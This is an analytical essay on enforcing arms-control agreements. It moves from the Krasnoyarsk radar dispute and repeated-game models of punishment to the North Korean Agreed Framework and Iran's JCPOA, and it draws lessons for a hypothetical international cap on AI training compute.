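The Soviet Union wanted much more from the ABM Treaty, mainly because the treaty stood in the way of SDI. Its negotiators spent years trying to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for concessions. They accused the United States of building two illegal radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which was on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that the treaty allowed it to modernise existing radars at those sites. From 1985 the Soviet side offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at the other two sites. In October 1987 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction without waiting for a deal. Secretary of State George Shultz told him that the radar had to be dismantled.

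In 1988 the Soviet Union offered to remove the electronics from its Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States would observe a strict interpretation of the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* objected that Moscow was offering to stop violating a treaty if Washington would go on obeying it. Gorbachev then proposed turning the station into an international space centre. In September 1989 he promised to dismantle it unconditionally. The next month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar clearly violated the treaty.

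Koch and colleagues think American firmness was the main reason, and Gorbachev's arrival the second. The United States kept demanding dismantlement throughout, and Moscow tried one fallback after another until it ran out. In July 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked one of the Soviet offers more directly to the threat of declaring a material breach.

The Soviet papers make that link doubtful. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, published documents kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. In one, from November 1987, senior ministers already listed removing the radar's equipment as a last resort, in return for a ten-year American promise not to leave the treaty. Powell's paper, written before Reagan's advisers met to discuss a declaration, also noted Soviet hints about taking the radar down. The threat may have brought the offer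 forward but did not create it. By the time Gorbachev dropped his conditions, Reagan had been out of office for eight months. Koch and colleagues themselves note that the United States threatened few consequences and designed none specifically for the radar.

Gorbachev's change of policy cannot be the whole explanation either, because he defended the radar for four and a half years. He knew enough to concede earlier. Shevardnadze told parliament that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, but Katayev had written in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty, and Hoffman points out that Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' paper of 1987. Gorbachev increasingly wanted a strategic arms treaty and lower military spending, and the radar was holding up the treaty and costing money.

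A third possibility is that the radar was not worth keeping. It was unfinished, and the CIA considered it potentially quite vulnerable to attack. That probably made it easier to surrender, but it does not explain the delay. The radar would have filled a gap in Soviet warning of an attack, and there were complaints, apparently from the military, when the leadership gave it up. It was also useful in bargaining, and pride was involved. *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted an ambassador who said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

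The radar's modest value helps explain why Moscow could accept losing it, Gorbachev's wish for START helps explain when Moscow gave it up, and American firmness best explains the terms. Without that firmness, Gorbachev would probably have obtained something in return for the radar, perhaps an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty or a concession over Thule and Fylingdales.

Although the United States had refused to give anything in return for compliance, Shultz was prepared to make compliance less humiliating. The Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* records that he was willing to consider a joint statement alongside dismantlement, which would express American satisfaction with the ABM Treaty but no commitment to it. Moscow could also have salvaged part of its investment for other uses.

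Staying in the treaty probably helped too. Shevardnadze defended the decision by saying that "we are saving the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, 1989), an argument he could not have made if the United States had withdrawn in 1988. He added that the decision opened the way to a strategic treaty and gave Moscow the right to demand an answer about Greenland and England.

Demolition of the radar was slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence of demolition in May 1990, eight months after Gorbachev's promise. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Washington agreed in principle that Russia could turn what remained into a furniture factory. By February 1993, five of the receiver building's nineteen storeys were left.

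### Krasnoyarsk as one case in four

Koch and colleagues asked the same twelve questions about Krasnoyarsk and three other disputes. They asked what kind of government the violator had, what it hoped to gain, and whether it had accepted the agreement freely. They also asked how easy the violation was to hide, how many states had to respond, what penalties and inducements those states used, and which side cared more about the outcome.

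| Dispute | How the violator accepted the limits | Main responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Versailles Treaty, 1919–1935 | Under duress after losing a war | Occupation or the threat of it, later inaction | Hitler openly rejected the limits |
| Soviet Union and the Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1993 | Willingly | Years of diplomatic pressure | The Soviet Union admitted the violation and dismantled the radar |
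| Iraq and United Nations disarmament demands, 1991–2003 | Under duress after losing a war | Sanctions, inspections, air strikes, invasion | War settled the question |
| North Korea's nuclear commitments, 1992–2009 | Mostly willingly, but as a temporary expedient | Sanctions, inducements, talks | North Korea kept its weapons programme |

Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments and governments forced into an agreement cheat more. They think unequal stakes may matter most. In every case except Krasnoyarsk, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. The threat of military action was often the most effective inducement to comply, although the British and American air strikes on Iraq in 1998 made it less cooperative. They also find bilateral agreements easier to enforce, since a group of allies would probably not have kept demanding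 for six years that the Soviet Union destroy the radar. But they warn that bilateral agreements can also fail, as the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea did.

Four cases cannot support all of this. The only peaceful success was also the only purely bilateral agreement and the only case in which the violator expected to be caught. Its leadership changed halfway through, and it could give up the forbidden object without endangering the regime. Any of these might explain the result. The finding about authoritarian governments has a different weakness. Every case began with a known cheat, and none of the accused was an established democracy, so there is nothing to compare the authoritarian governments with. (Weimar Germany was a democracy, but a new one with an army that largely went its own way.)

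Koch and colleagues admit that the sample may look skewed, but reply that arms-control agreements that were never violated are rare. This rarity doesn't show that deterrence rarely works, because a treaty can be violated once after preventing several other violations.

SALT II would have been a useful fifth case. It was also a bilateral agreement between the same two governments, and the American administration was at least as firm, yet the Soviet Union kept the SS-25. The SS-25 was a working missile that the Soviet Union wanted, whereas it could dismantle an unfinished radar with little loss.

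## What repeated-game theory and experiments say about punishment, 1984–2012

The parties to an arms-control agreement usually have to decide whether to cheat year after year, whereas Iklé's arithmetic treated cheating as a single bet. If both want the agreement to continue, the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter cheating without any further penalty. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984).

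For a training cap between A and B, one round of the game might be the half-year between two meetings of the joint commission.

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A exceeds the cap | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, each side does better by exceeding the cap whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. Repetition can change this, because A can base what it does in later rounds on what B does now.

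### How long a punishment has to last

Let w be the weight a party puts on a payoff one round ahead, compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and because the agreement might end for unrelated reasons. Suppose that after any breach both sides exceed the cap for ever. If B complies, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. If B breaches, it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Compliance is at least as good for B when

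3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. If B gives the next round less weight than that, even permanent punishment will not deter it.

Suppose the punishment lasts n rounds, after which both sides return to the cap. B gains 2 from its breach (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every round of punishment (1 instead of 3). The punishment deters B if w + w² + … + wⁿ is at least 1. At a weight of 0.9, one round gives 0.9, which is just too little, and two rounds give 1.71. So A can deter B by suspending the cap for a year. B would lose nine times what it gained if the punishment were permanent, but this is unnecessary because two rounds already make cheating a losing choice. If B is less patient, with a weight of 0.6, deterring it takes three rounds.

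### False alarms

The extra severity becomes harmful once inspectors make mistakes. Suppose that in 5% of the rounds in which both sides comply, the chip-hours do not add up and both sides treat this as a breach. Under permanent punishment, cooperation ends after an average of 20 rounds, or ten years of half-yearly meetings, even though nobody has cheated. With a two-round suspension, the parties lose an average of two rounds of cooperation out of every 22.

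Short punishments, however, deter only if inspectors catch most real breaches. The table shows this trade-off for a weight of 0.9. The average payoff would be 3 without false alarms.

| Length of punishment | Average payoff per round when both comply | Lowest chance of detecting a breach that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 2.84 | 68% |
| 4 rounds | 2.73 | 42% |
| 10 rounds | 2.55 | 27% |
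| Permanent | 2.38 | 21% |

If inspectors catch 70% of breaches, A needs to threaten no more than a two-round suspension. If they catch only 30%, it needs to threaten close to ten rounds, and the parties lose the agreement's benefits for that long after every false alarm. Better inspection therefore lets the parties agree on milder punishments, and it also catches more breaches.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) works out the general theory of such punishments for a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. The firms cannot see each other's output, only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. They therefore set a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict output again. The agreement holds if a firm would gain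 no more profit by slightly overproducing than it would lose through the higher risk of triggering a period of competition.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price only means demand was weak. Green and Porter explain that the firms carry out the punishment anyway because, if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce and the restraint would disappear. In a numerical example close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, a punishment begins in 2.5% of normal weeks and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none has cheated. Green and Porter add that the most profitable cartel would restrict output less than a monopolist would, because a smaller temptation to cheat makes price wars rarer and shorter. The equivalent for a training cap would be a somewhat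 higher limit that the parties can enforce with milder punishments.

A could not lawfully run such a scheme alone, since Article 60 and the rules on countermeasures both require a real breach. The parties would have to write it into the agreement. They might provide that if unexplained chip-hours exceed a stated figure, the cap lapses for a year and then returns, without an accusation against anyone. But both sides could use that year to train large models, which they would still have afterwards.

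The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied repeated-game models to arms control in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). A government has only imperfect intelligence about its rival's weapons programme, so if it responds to every apparent increase, it may start an arms race that neither side wanted. They concluded that a government should respond only when the evidence passes some threshold, and should keep its response limited.

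### Generosity and contrition

A matching response also handles errors badly. The best-known version is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the repeated game against each other. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. However rare the errors, over a long game the two players average 2.25 points a round, the same as if each chose every move by coin toss.

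*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared ways of stopping this echo. Its generous tit for tat leaves 10% of the other side's defections unpunished, which ends the cycle after about nine retaliations on average, whoever made the original mistake. Contrite tit for tat is ordinary tit for tat, except that a player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation without answering it, so the cycle ends after one retaliation. The paper also tested Pavlov, which repeats its last move if the result was good and switches if it was bad.

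Wu and Axelrod entered generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and Pavlov against the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance of each move being reversed. The generous version ranked above all 63, and the contrite version ranked above all but five. Pavlov ranked below 55 of them because it goes back to cooperating after one round of mutual defection, which is too short to deter anyone with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When Wu and Axelrod then let successful strategies spread over 2,000 generations, contrite tit for tat grew to 97% of the population. They explain in their paper, reprinted in Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, that contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes, so it works best when the other players correct theirs.

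Under the contrite strategy, if A's or B's engineers miscount, that party should admit it and accept a limited response. That is good advice, but the errors in this tournament were slips in carrying out a move, and both players could see what had happened. If A's inspectors report a run that never took place, B has nothing to be contrite about and will see A's response as the first breach, though generosity still helps.

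Tournament results also depend on which strategies enter. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about a rerun of the second tournament with every other available strategy added, reports that the best original entry came 16th. Most of the strategies above it were trained by reinforcement learning. The post still recommends generosity in noisy games, but it recommends responding more readily to defection in short ones.

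### People in a noisy game

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people, rather than computer programs, respond to a breach that may have been an accident. The 384 volunteers at Harvard played in anonymous pairs over a computer network. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds, and then everybody got a new partner. To cooperate, a player paid a cost to give the partner a benefit of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that cost, depending on the session.

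In the main sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's resulting move, so they could not tell whether the partner had meant it. One set of control sessions used an error rate of 1/16 and another used zero, both with the benefit at four times the cost.

When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times the cost, players cooperated in 32% of rounds, although the theory predicts that nobody should. At the higher ratios, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. Errors made players slower to punish. In the sessions with a ratio of four, 42% of players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection when there were no errors, compared with 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection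 to chance.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used and calculated what each strategy would earn on average against that mix of opponents. The table covers the lowest and highest ratios in the main sessions.

| Strategy | When it defects | Share at ratio 1.5 | Points per game | Share at ratio 4 | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | In every round | 29% | 3.73 | 23% | 21.04 |
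| Grim | For ever after a single defection | 14% | 3.02 | 4% | 23.99 |
| Tit for tat | Once after each defection | 19% | 2.40 | 7% | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | After two defections in a row | 5% | 1.53 | 20% | 29.67 |
| Two tits for two tats | Twice after two defections in a row | 0% | 1.86 | 12% | 29.62 |
| Lenient grim | For ever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 6% | 1.79 | 11% | 29.23 |

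At the high ratio, the grim strategy earned 19% less than tit for two tats. But lenient grim, which also punishes permanently, earned nearly as much as the forgiving strategies because it waited for three bad rounds first. In these games, holding back at the first defection mattered more than forgiving later, though the games were short, so even a permanent punishment did not last long. At the low ratio, the ranking was completely different, and players who always defected did best. The case for patience with a violator therefore depends on how much the agreement is worth.

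Leniency can also invite abuse. If B knows that A will ignore any single breach, it can break the cap every other round and never face a response. A strategy that defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned 0.2% more at the high ratio than any strategy people used. Nobody seems to have tried it, but a government with a legal department and years to study the agreement would probably find the loophole.

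Almost a quarter of the players in the high-ratio sessions always defected, although this earned them 29% less than the best strategy in use. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that many never tried cooperation long enough to discover that it was more profitable.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the experiment, from 2016, which succeeded. But the players' situation was very different from that of two governments. They took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision, earned about $22 a session and never met the same partner twice. The experiment supports giving a first ambiguous breach the benefit of the doubt when the agreement is valuable, but it provides little evidence about a breach that A knows was deliberate.

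### When the punisher also suffers

The punishments described so far hurt A as well as B. During a two-round suspension, both sides get 1 instead of 3. Once B has breached, both would do better to skip the punishment and return to the cap immediately, and a joint commission makes it easy for them to agree to do so. If B foresees this, A's threat no longer deters it. Game theorists call this problem renegotiation. Green and Porter's answer, that everyone understands why the punishment is necessary, shows that no firm gains by dropping it alone, but all of them would still gain by dropping it together.

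Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin's solution, in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), is to choose punishments that the injured party would rather carry out than waive. Suppose that after B breaches, it must keep to the cap for one round while A exceeds it. A gets 5 instead of the normal 3, so it prefers to carry out the punishment. B gets 0 instead of 3, and with the next round weighted at 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7, more than the 2 it gained from the breach. B accepts the punishment because refusing would postpone its return to the normal payoff. One round of this punishment is therefore enough to deter a breach, whereas one round of mutual breach was not.

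But if A fears very large models, it would not want the over-cap run and would need some other compensation. B could hand over chips or admit extra inspectors before A restores the withheld data. With parallel measures designed this way, A would lose the compensation if it forgave B too early.

More parties make renegotiation harder to prevent. Suppose ten states join a cap, and each one that complies loses 3 but gives every member, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If B alone breaches, it gets 9, a gain of 2. If the other nine then exceed the cap for one round while B complies, each of them gets only the 1 that B provides, so they would rather overlook the breach and keep getting 7. With these numbers, members are willing to punish only if there are four or fewer of them, and with four, full compliance gives each just 1.

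The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that an agreement can keep a large membership when full cooperation would improve only slightly on what countries do anyway, but that only a few countries will stay in when the possible gains are large.

The limit is less strict if only some members punish. If three of the ten exceed the cap for a round, each of the three gets 7, the same as before. B gets 4, a loss worth 2.7, which is again enough to deter it. But the six bystanders also drop from 7 to 4, and they would have to trust the three with permission to train models above the cap.

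A penalty that falls on B alone would be better. In an essay on norms in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod argues that simple reciprocity fails in large groups because players have no way to aim punishment at the defector. He then studied a game in which players can punish individual defectors at some loss to themselves, and found that norms became stable only when players also punished those who failed to punish. Under a training cap, members could stop selling chips to B and to any state that kept supplying B. The sellers would lose some trade, but nobody would have to train a forbidden model.

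### Management or enforcement

Everything so far assumes that the violator chose to cheat because it expected to gain. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that this is the exception, because states negotiate treaties that suit them and generally intend to keep them. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, or because the government lacks the means or needs more time to do what it promised. Sanctions take a lot of effort to organise and do little to solve these problems. Chayes and Chayes recommended making each party's conduct open to view, helping governments that cannot comply, and setting up procedures to settle what the text means.

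Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little attention to enforcement, but they objected to the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to sign, and they often sign ones that require hardly more than they would have done anyway. If nobody could afford a training run above 10³⁰ FLOP, a cap at that level would have perfect compliance, but we would learn nothing from it about how to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

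They emphasize depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements tend to bring larger benefits but also larger temptations to cheat. Suppose a stricter cap raises the payoff from joint compliance from 3 to 4, and the payoff from cheating alone from 5 to 10. B now gains 6 by breaching, and each round of punishment lowers its payoff by 3. At a weight of 0.9, two rounds amount to a loss of only 5.1, so A has to threaten three.

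Both problems occurred in the Cold War disputes. The two governments quarreled over the SS-19 because they had never agreed what a heavy missile was, and no penalty could have settled the definition. The Krasnoyarsk radar was apparently a deliberate breach.

The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A usually can't tell at first whether B cheated or miscounted, and it loses little by asking early. But Downs and colleagues seem right about the cases that would decide whether a training cap lasts. A useful cap would be deep, because it would stop companies and governments from training models they badly want. Clear definitions and technical help would remove many of the small breaches, but A would still need a credible response to the large ones.

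### What the models assume

These results require the game to last long enough for future rounds to matter. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can punish a breach in it, so both will cheat then. Because each side can foresee this, neither has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A cap with a fixed expiry date has this weakness, although people in experiments often cooperate for a while anyway. Uncertainty about when the game will end does less damage, because it only lowers w.

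The repeated-game models also assume that a breach does not change the game that follows. B can gain 2 in one round, but not an advantage that changes every later payoff. A cartel can recover from lost profits, and the parties to a training agreement could perhaps recover from a year without inspections. They might not recover if one of them trains a model above the cap. If one breach can end the game, the threat of later punishment cannot deter it.

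Finally, A has to notice the breach reasonably soon. In the basic game, A responds after one round. If B can instead exceed the cap for two rounds before A finds out, then at a weight of 0.9 a two-round punishment no longer deters B, though a three-round punishment would. If B can hide its conduct for seven rounds, or three and a half years of half-yearly meetings, even permanent punishment fails, because B has already gained more than it stands to lose. American analysts took about two years to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though it was about as hard to hide as anything a treaty has banned.

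## North Korea and Iran, 1994–2026

In the Cold War disputes both sides had accepted limits on their own weapons, so an injured party could respond by exceeding them. In two later agreements, North Korea and Iran accepted limits on their nuclear programmes in return for fuel, reactors or relief from sanctions from other countries. When North Korea broke its promises, the United States could respond within the deal only by cutting the benefits. That is a smaller burden than the double sacrifice Iklé described, and it is easier to reverse, since halted oil shipments can resume. But a violator that loses its benefits has little reason to keep the limits it was still observing.

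### The freeze at Yongbyon

In the early 1990s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. After a long crisis, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, which is summarised in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought sanctions had done much to persuade North Korea.

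North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA kept inspectors there. About 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, went into sealed storage on the site. In return, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, North Korea was to get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by 2003. Until the first was finished, it would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

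The deal put North Korea's hardest obligations last. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until the first new reactor was well advanced, just before the key nuclear components arrived. It did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until both new ones were complete. Meanwhile, the rods stayed in North Korea. The reactor project fell years behind schedule, and builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

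In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told North Korean officials that the United States knew they had a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Americans said the officials admitted it, which North Korea later denied. In November the consortium running the project decided to stop the oil deliveries from December. North Korea then broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993. It restarted its reactor, separated the plutonium in the rods, and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

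### Whether stopping the oil was a mistake

Supporters of ending the deal could point to a real violation. The Agreed Framework froze only the plutonium facilities, but it also obliged North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. An enrichment plant is easier to hide than a reactor. As the secret programme grew, the visible freeze would have protected the United States less, while the United States kept supplying oil in return for it. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The immediate response was also fairly mild, since the consortium kept building the reactors for another year after the oil stopped, and North Korea itself ended the freeze.

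Critics reply that the United States had little reason to risk the freeze so soon, because the plutonium already existed and North Korea could separate it within months, while enrichment was years away. By 2007 American intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that a production-scale enrichment programme existed. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010, after it had already carried out two nuclear tests. Some American officials had also wanted to end the deal before the enrichment charge gave them grounds to do so. The drafters of Article 60 had worried about similar cases, in which a state uses a violation as a pretext for ending a treaty.

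The critics seem right about how to rank the two dangers. Nobody can know whether continued oil shipments would have persuaded North Korea to end enrichment, and it might have dropped the freeze later at a time of its own choosing. But the United States had a better way to apply pressure, because the deal already made delivery of the key reactor components conditional on North Korea's full compliance with IAEA inspections. Washington could have withheld the components and kept the oil flowing, at least while it pressed for access to the suspected programme. North Korea would then have lost the long-term benefit it wanted but kept the oil it was receiving in return for the freeze.

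The freeze had a permanent effect on two larger reactors under construction in 1994, which by American estimates could have produced plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. They decayed during the eight years of the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. The fuel rods, however, were as useful in 2003 as they had been in 1994. Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that American intelligence thought North Korea had probably built at least one weapon already, so a return to zero weapons had never been part of the deal.

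If an agreement supplies chips in return for a cap on training, the reactor project is a better model than the oil shipments. Supplying countries could respond to a breach by withholding future chips or spare parts, but they could not recover chips already delivered. Cutting off all supplies might lead the violator to expel the inspectors who were counting those chips.

### How Iran reduced its compliance

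The 2015 Iran deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), dealt with the stockpile problem directly. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%, for 15 years. It had to sell any excess abroad or dilute it. The deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, also capped the Natanz enrichment plant at 5,060 older centrifuges, barred enrichment at the underground Fordow site and gave the IAEA extensive access. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb (its "breakout time").

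President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran kept to the limits for another year. The Europeans promised to preserve Iran's trade, but most of their companies left because they feared losing access to the American market. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would reduce its compliance in steps, roughly 60 days apart, and would reverse them if it got the promised economic benefits.

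Iran exceeded the stockpile limit and then the enrichment limit in July 2019. It dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and abandoned the cap on the number of centrifuges in January 2020. Inspectors remained throughout these five steps. Later steps were less orderly. After the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, which began in January 2021. Iran went to 60% that April, days after sabotage at Natanz.

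The stockpile figures below come from IAEA reports, which give the mass of the uranium alone. Measured that way, the 300 kg limit is about 203 kg. The last column uses the standard formula for separative work, the usual measure of enrichment effort, and assumes that the plant starts with natural uranium and discards material at 0.3%.

| Stage | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Share of the work needed for 90% uranium |
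|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, to June 2019 | 3.67% | Under 203 kg | About 73% |
| First steps, November 2019 | 4.5% | 372 kg | About 76% |
| After the fifth step, February 2020 | 4.5% | 1,021 kg | About 76% |
| Enrichment to 20%, February 2021 | 20% | 2,968 kg, including 18 kg at up to 20% | About 95% |
| Enrichment to 60%, November 2021 | 60% | 2,490 kg, including 18 kg at up to 60% | About 99% |
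| Eve of the June 2025 war | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at up to 60% | About 99% |

Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. The percentages in the last column apply to each kilogram, so they do not mean that Iran was three-quarters of the way to a bomb while it complied. A small stock at 3.67% could not yield enough weapons-grade uranium, even if each kilogram needed little further work, so the deal limited both the enrichment level and the size of the stock. By June 2025 Iran had far exceeded both limits. Its 441 kg at 60% contained about 265 kg of the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had material for about ten.

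### Iran's claim under paragraphs 26 and 36

Iran did not describe its steps as violations. Paragraph 26 of the deal commits the American administration not to restore the sanctions it had lifted. It also records that Iran "has stated that it will treat" restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 lets a participant do the same over an unresolved complaint of significant non-performance, but only after a dispute procedure. A joint commission has 15 days to resolve the complaint, ministers and an advisory board can have another 15, and the commission then considers the board's opinion for up to five days. The parties can agree to extend the first two periods.

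Britain, France and Germany (the E3) rejected Iran's claim that it had a right to reduce compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* explains that the E3 started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and Iran started it later that year. In a 2025 letter, Iran argued that the procedure's history began earlier than the E3 said.

Iran has a stronger case than the word "breach" suggests, because the other participants had accepted a text stating what Iran would do if American sanctions returned, and the sanctions did return. Paragraph 26 is weaker as a source of legal right, because it records Iran's position without stating that the others agreed with it. Paragraph 36 states a right more plainly but requires Iran to go through the procedure first. The law of countermeasures broadly limits the size of a response and requires it to be reversible, but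 neither paragraph does, so Iran's promise to reverse its steps was a political commitment.

The United States had restored the sanctions, but Iran's steps also hurt the other parties. Iran had promised Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, as well as the United States, that it would not enrich uranium above 3.67%, and it could not exceed that limit without breaking its promise to all of them. Iran was in the same position as A under the ten-party training cap.

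### What the steps preserved

By moving gradually, Iran kept the deal's joint commission, most of its inspections until 2021, and United Nations sanctions relief until 2025. The Europeans had time to look for a compromise, and the deal still existed when an American administration wanted to return to it. Talks in Vienna began in April 2021 and came close to an agreement in 2022. Had Iran expelled the inspectors in 2018, the E3 would probably have joined the American sanctions at once. North Korea abandoned the whole freeze about two months after the decision to halt the oil shipments, and there was no comparable period for bargaining while the plutonium was still under seal.

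Iran could also have undone many of the steps by shipping out or diluting the uranium and putting centrifuges back into storage. But its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges, and no agreement could remove that knowledge. Each step also left less time to respond to the next. In 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put breakout time at one or two weeks.

Reduced monitoring may have done the most damage to any future agreement. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra inspection rules, and in 2022 it removed IAEA cameras after the agency's board criticised Iran. Inspectors could still measure the known stockpile, but they lost track of how many centrifuge parts Iran was making. If the parties had revived the deal, the IAEA would have had to reconstruct what happened in those years from Iranian records.

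Exceeding a training cap in steps would raise the same problem if inspections shrank along with compliance. But most of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium comes before 20% enrichment, whereas a training run at twice the cap uses twice the computation. A party that announced a 20% overrun would therefore have most of the computation left to do for a run at three times the cap, though it would already have the chips and a model it could keep training.

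### How snapback reverses the veto

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in six resolutions before 2015 and ended them when Iran carried out its first obligations under the deal. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions after a violation. Resolution 2231 therefore sets out a procedure, known as snapback, in which the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief.

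1. Any state participating in the deal tells the Council that it believes another is in "significant non-performance". It does not need anyone else's agreement.
2. A Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification. The resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member can defeat it.
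4. If the Council does not adopt it, all six earlier resolutions apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The state that complained can stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. Contracts signed before the sanctions return get some protection. The Council can also choose a different outcome, but that again requires a resolution, which a permanent member can veto.

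This gives one government great power over the others, but only one penalty. A stockpile of 301 kg would bring back the same six resolutions as a stockpile big enough for ten bombs. Carnegie Endowment (2015) warned soon after the deal that Iran's threat to stop performing if sanctions returned "could inhibit enforcement of some violations". That is roughly what happened. The E3 held the power for more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, but did not use it while they still hoped to revive the deal.

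The E3's power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. The process takes 30 days, so they had to notify the Council by about mid-September, within three months of a war, or lose their main threat.

### The notification of August 2025

The United States had already tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. In its submission to the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a "non-binding" political arrangement and that Resolution 2231 still gave it a fixed right to start the process. The drafters had not specified whether a state that had left the deal still counted as a "participant". Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed with the United States, and the Council's president took no action. Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost nobody treated them as in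 force.

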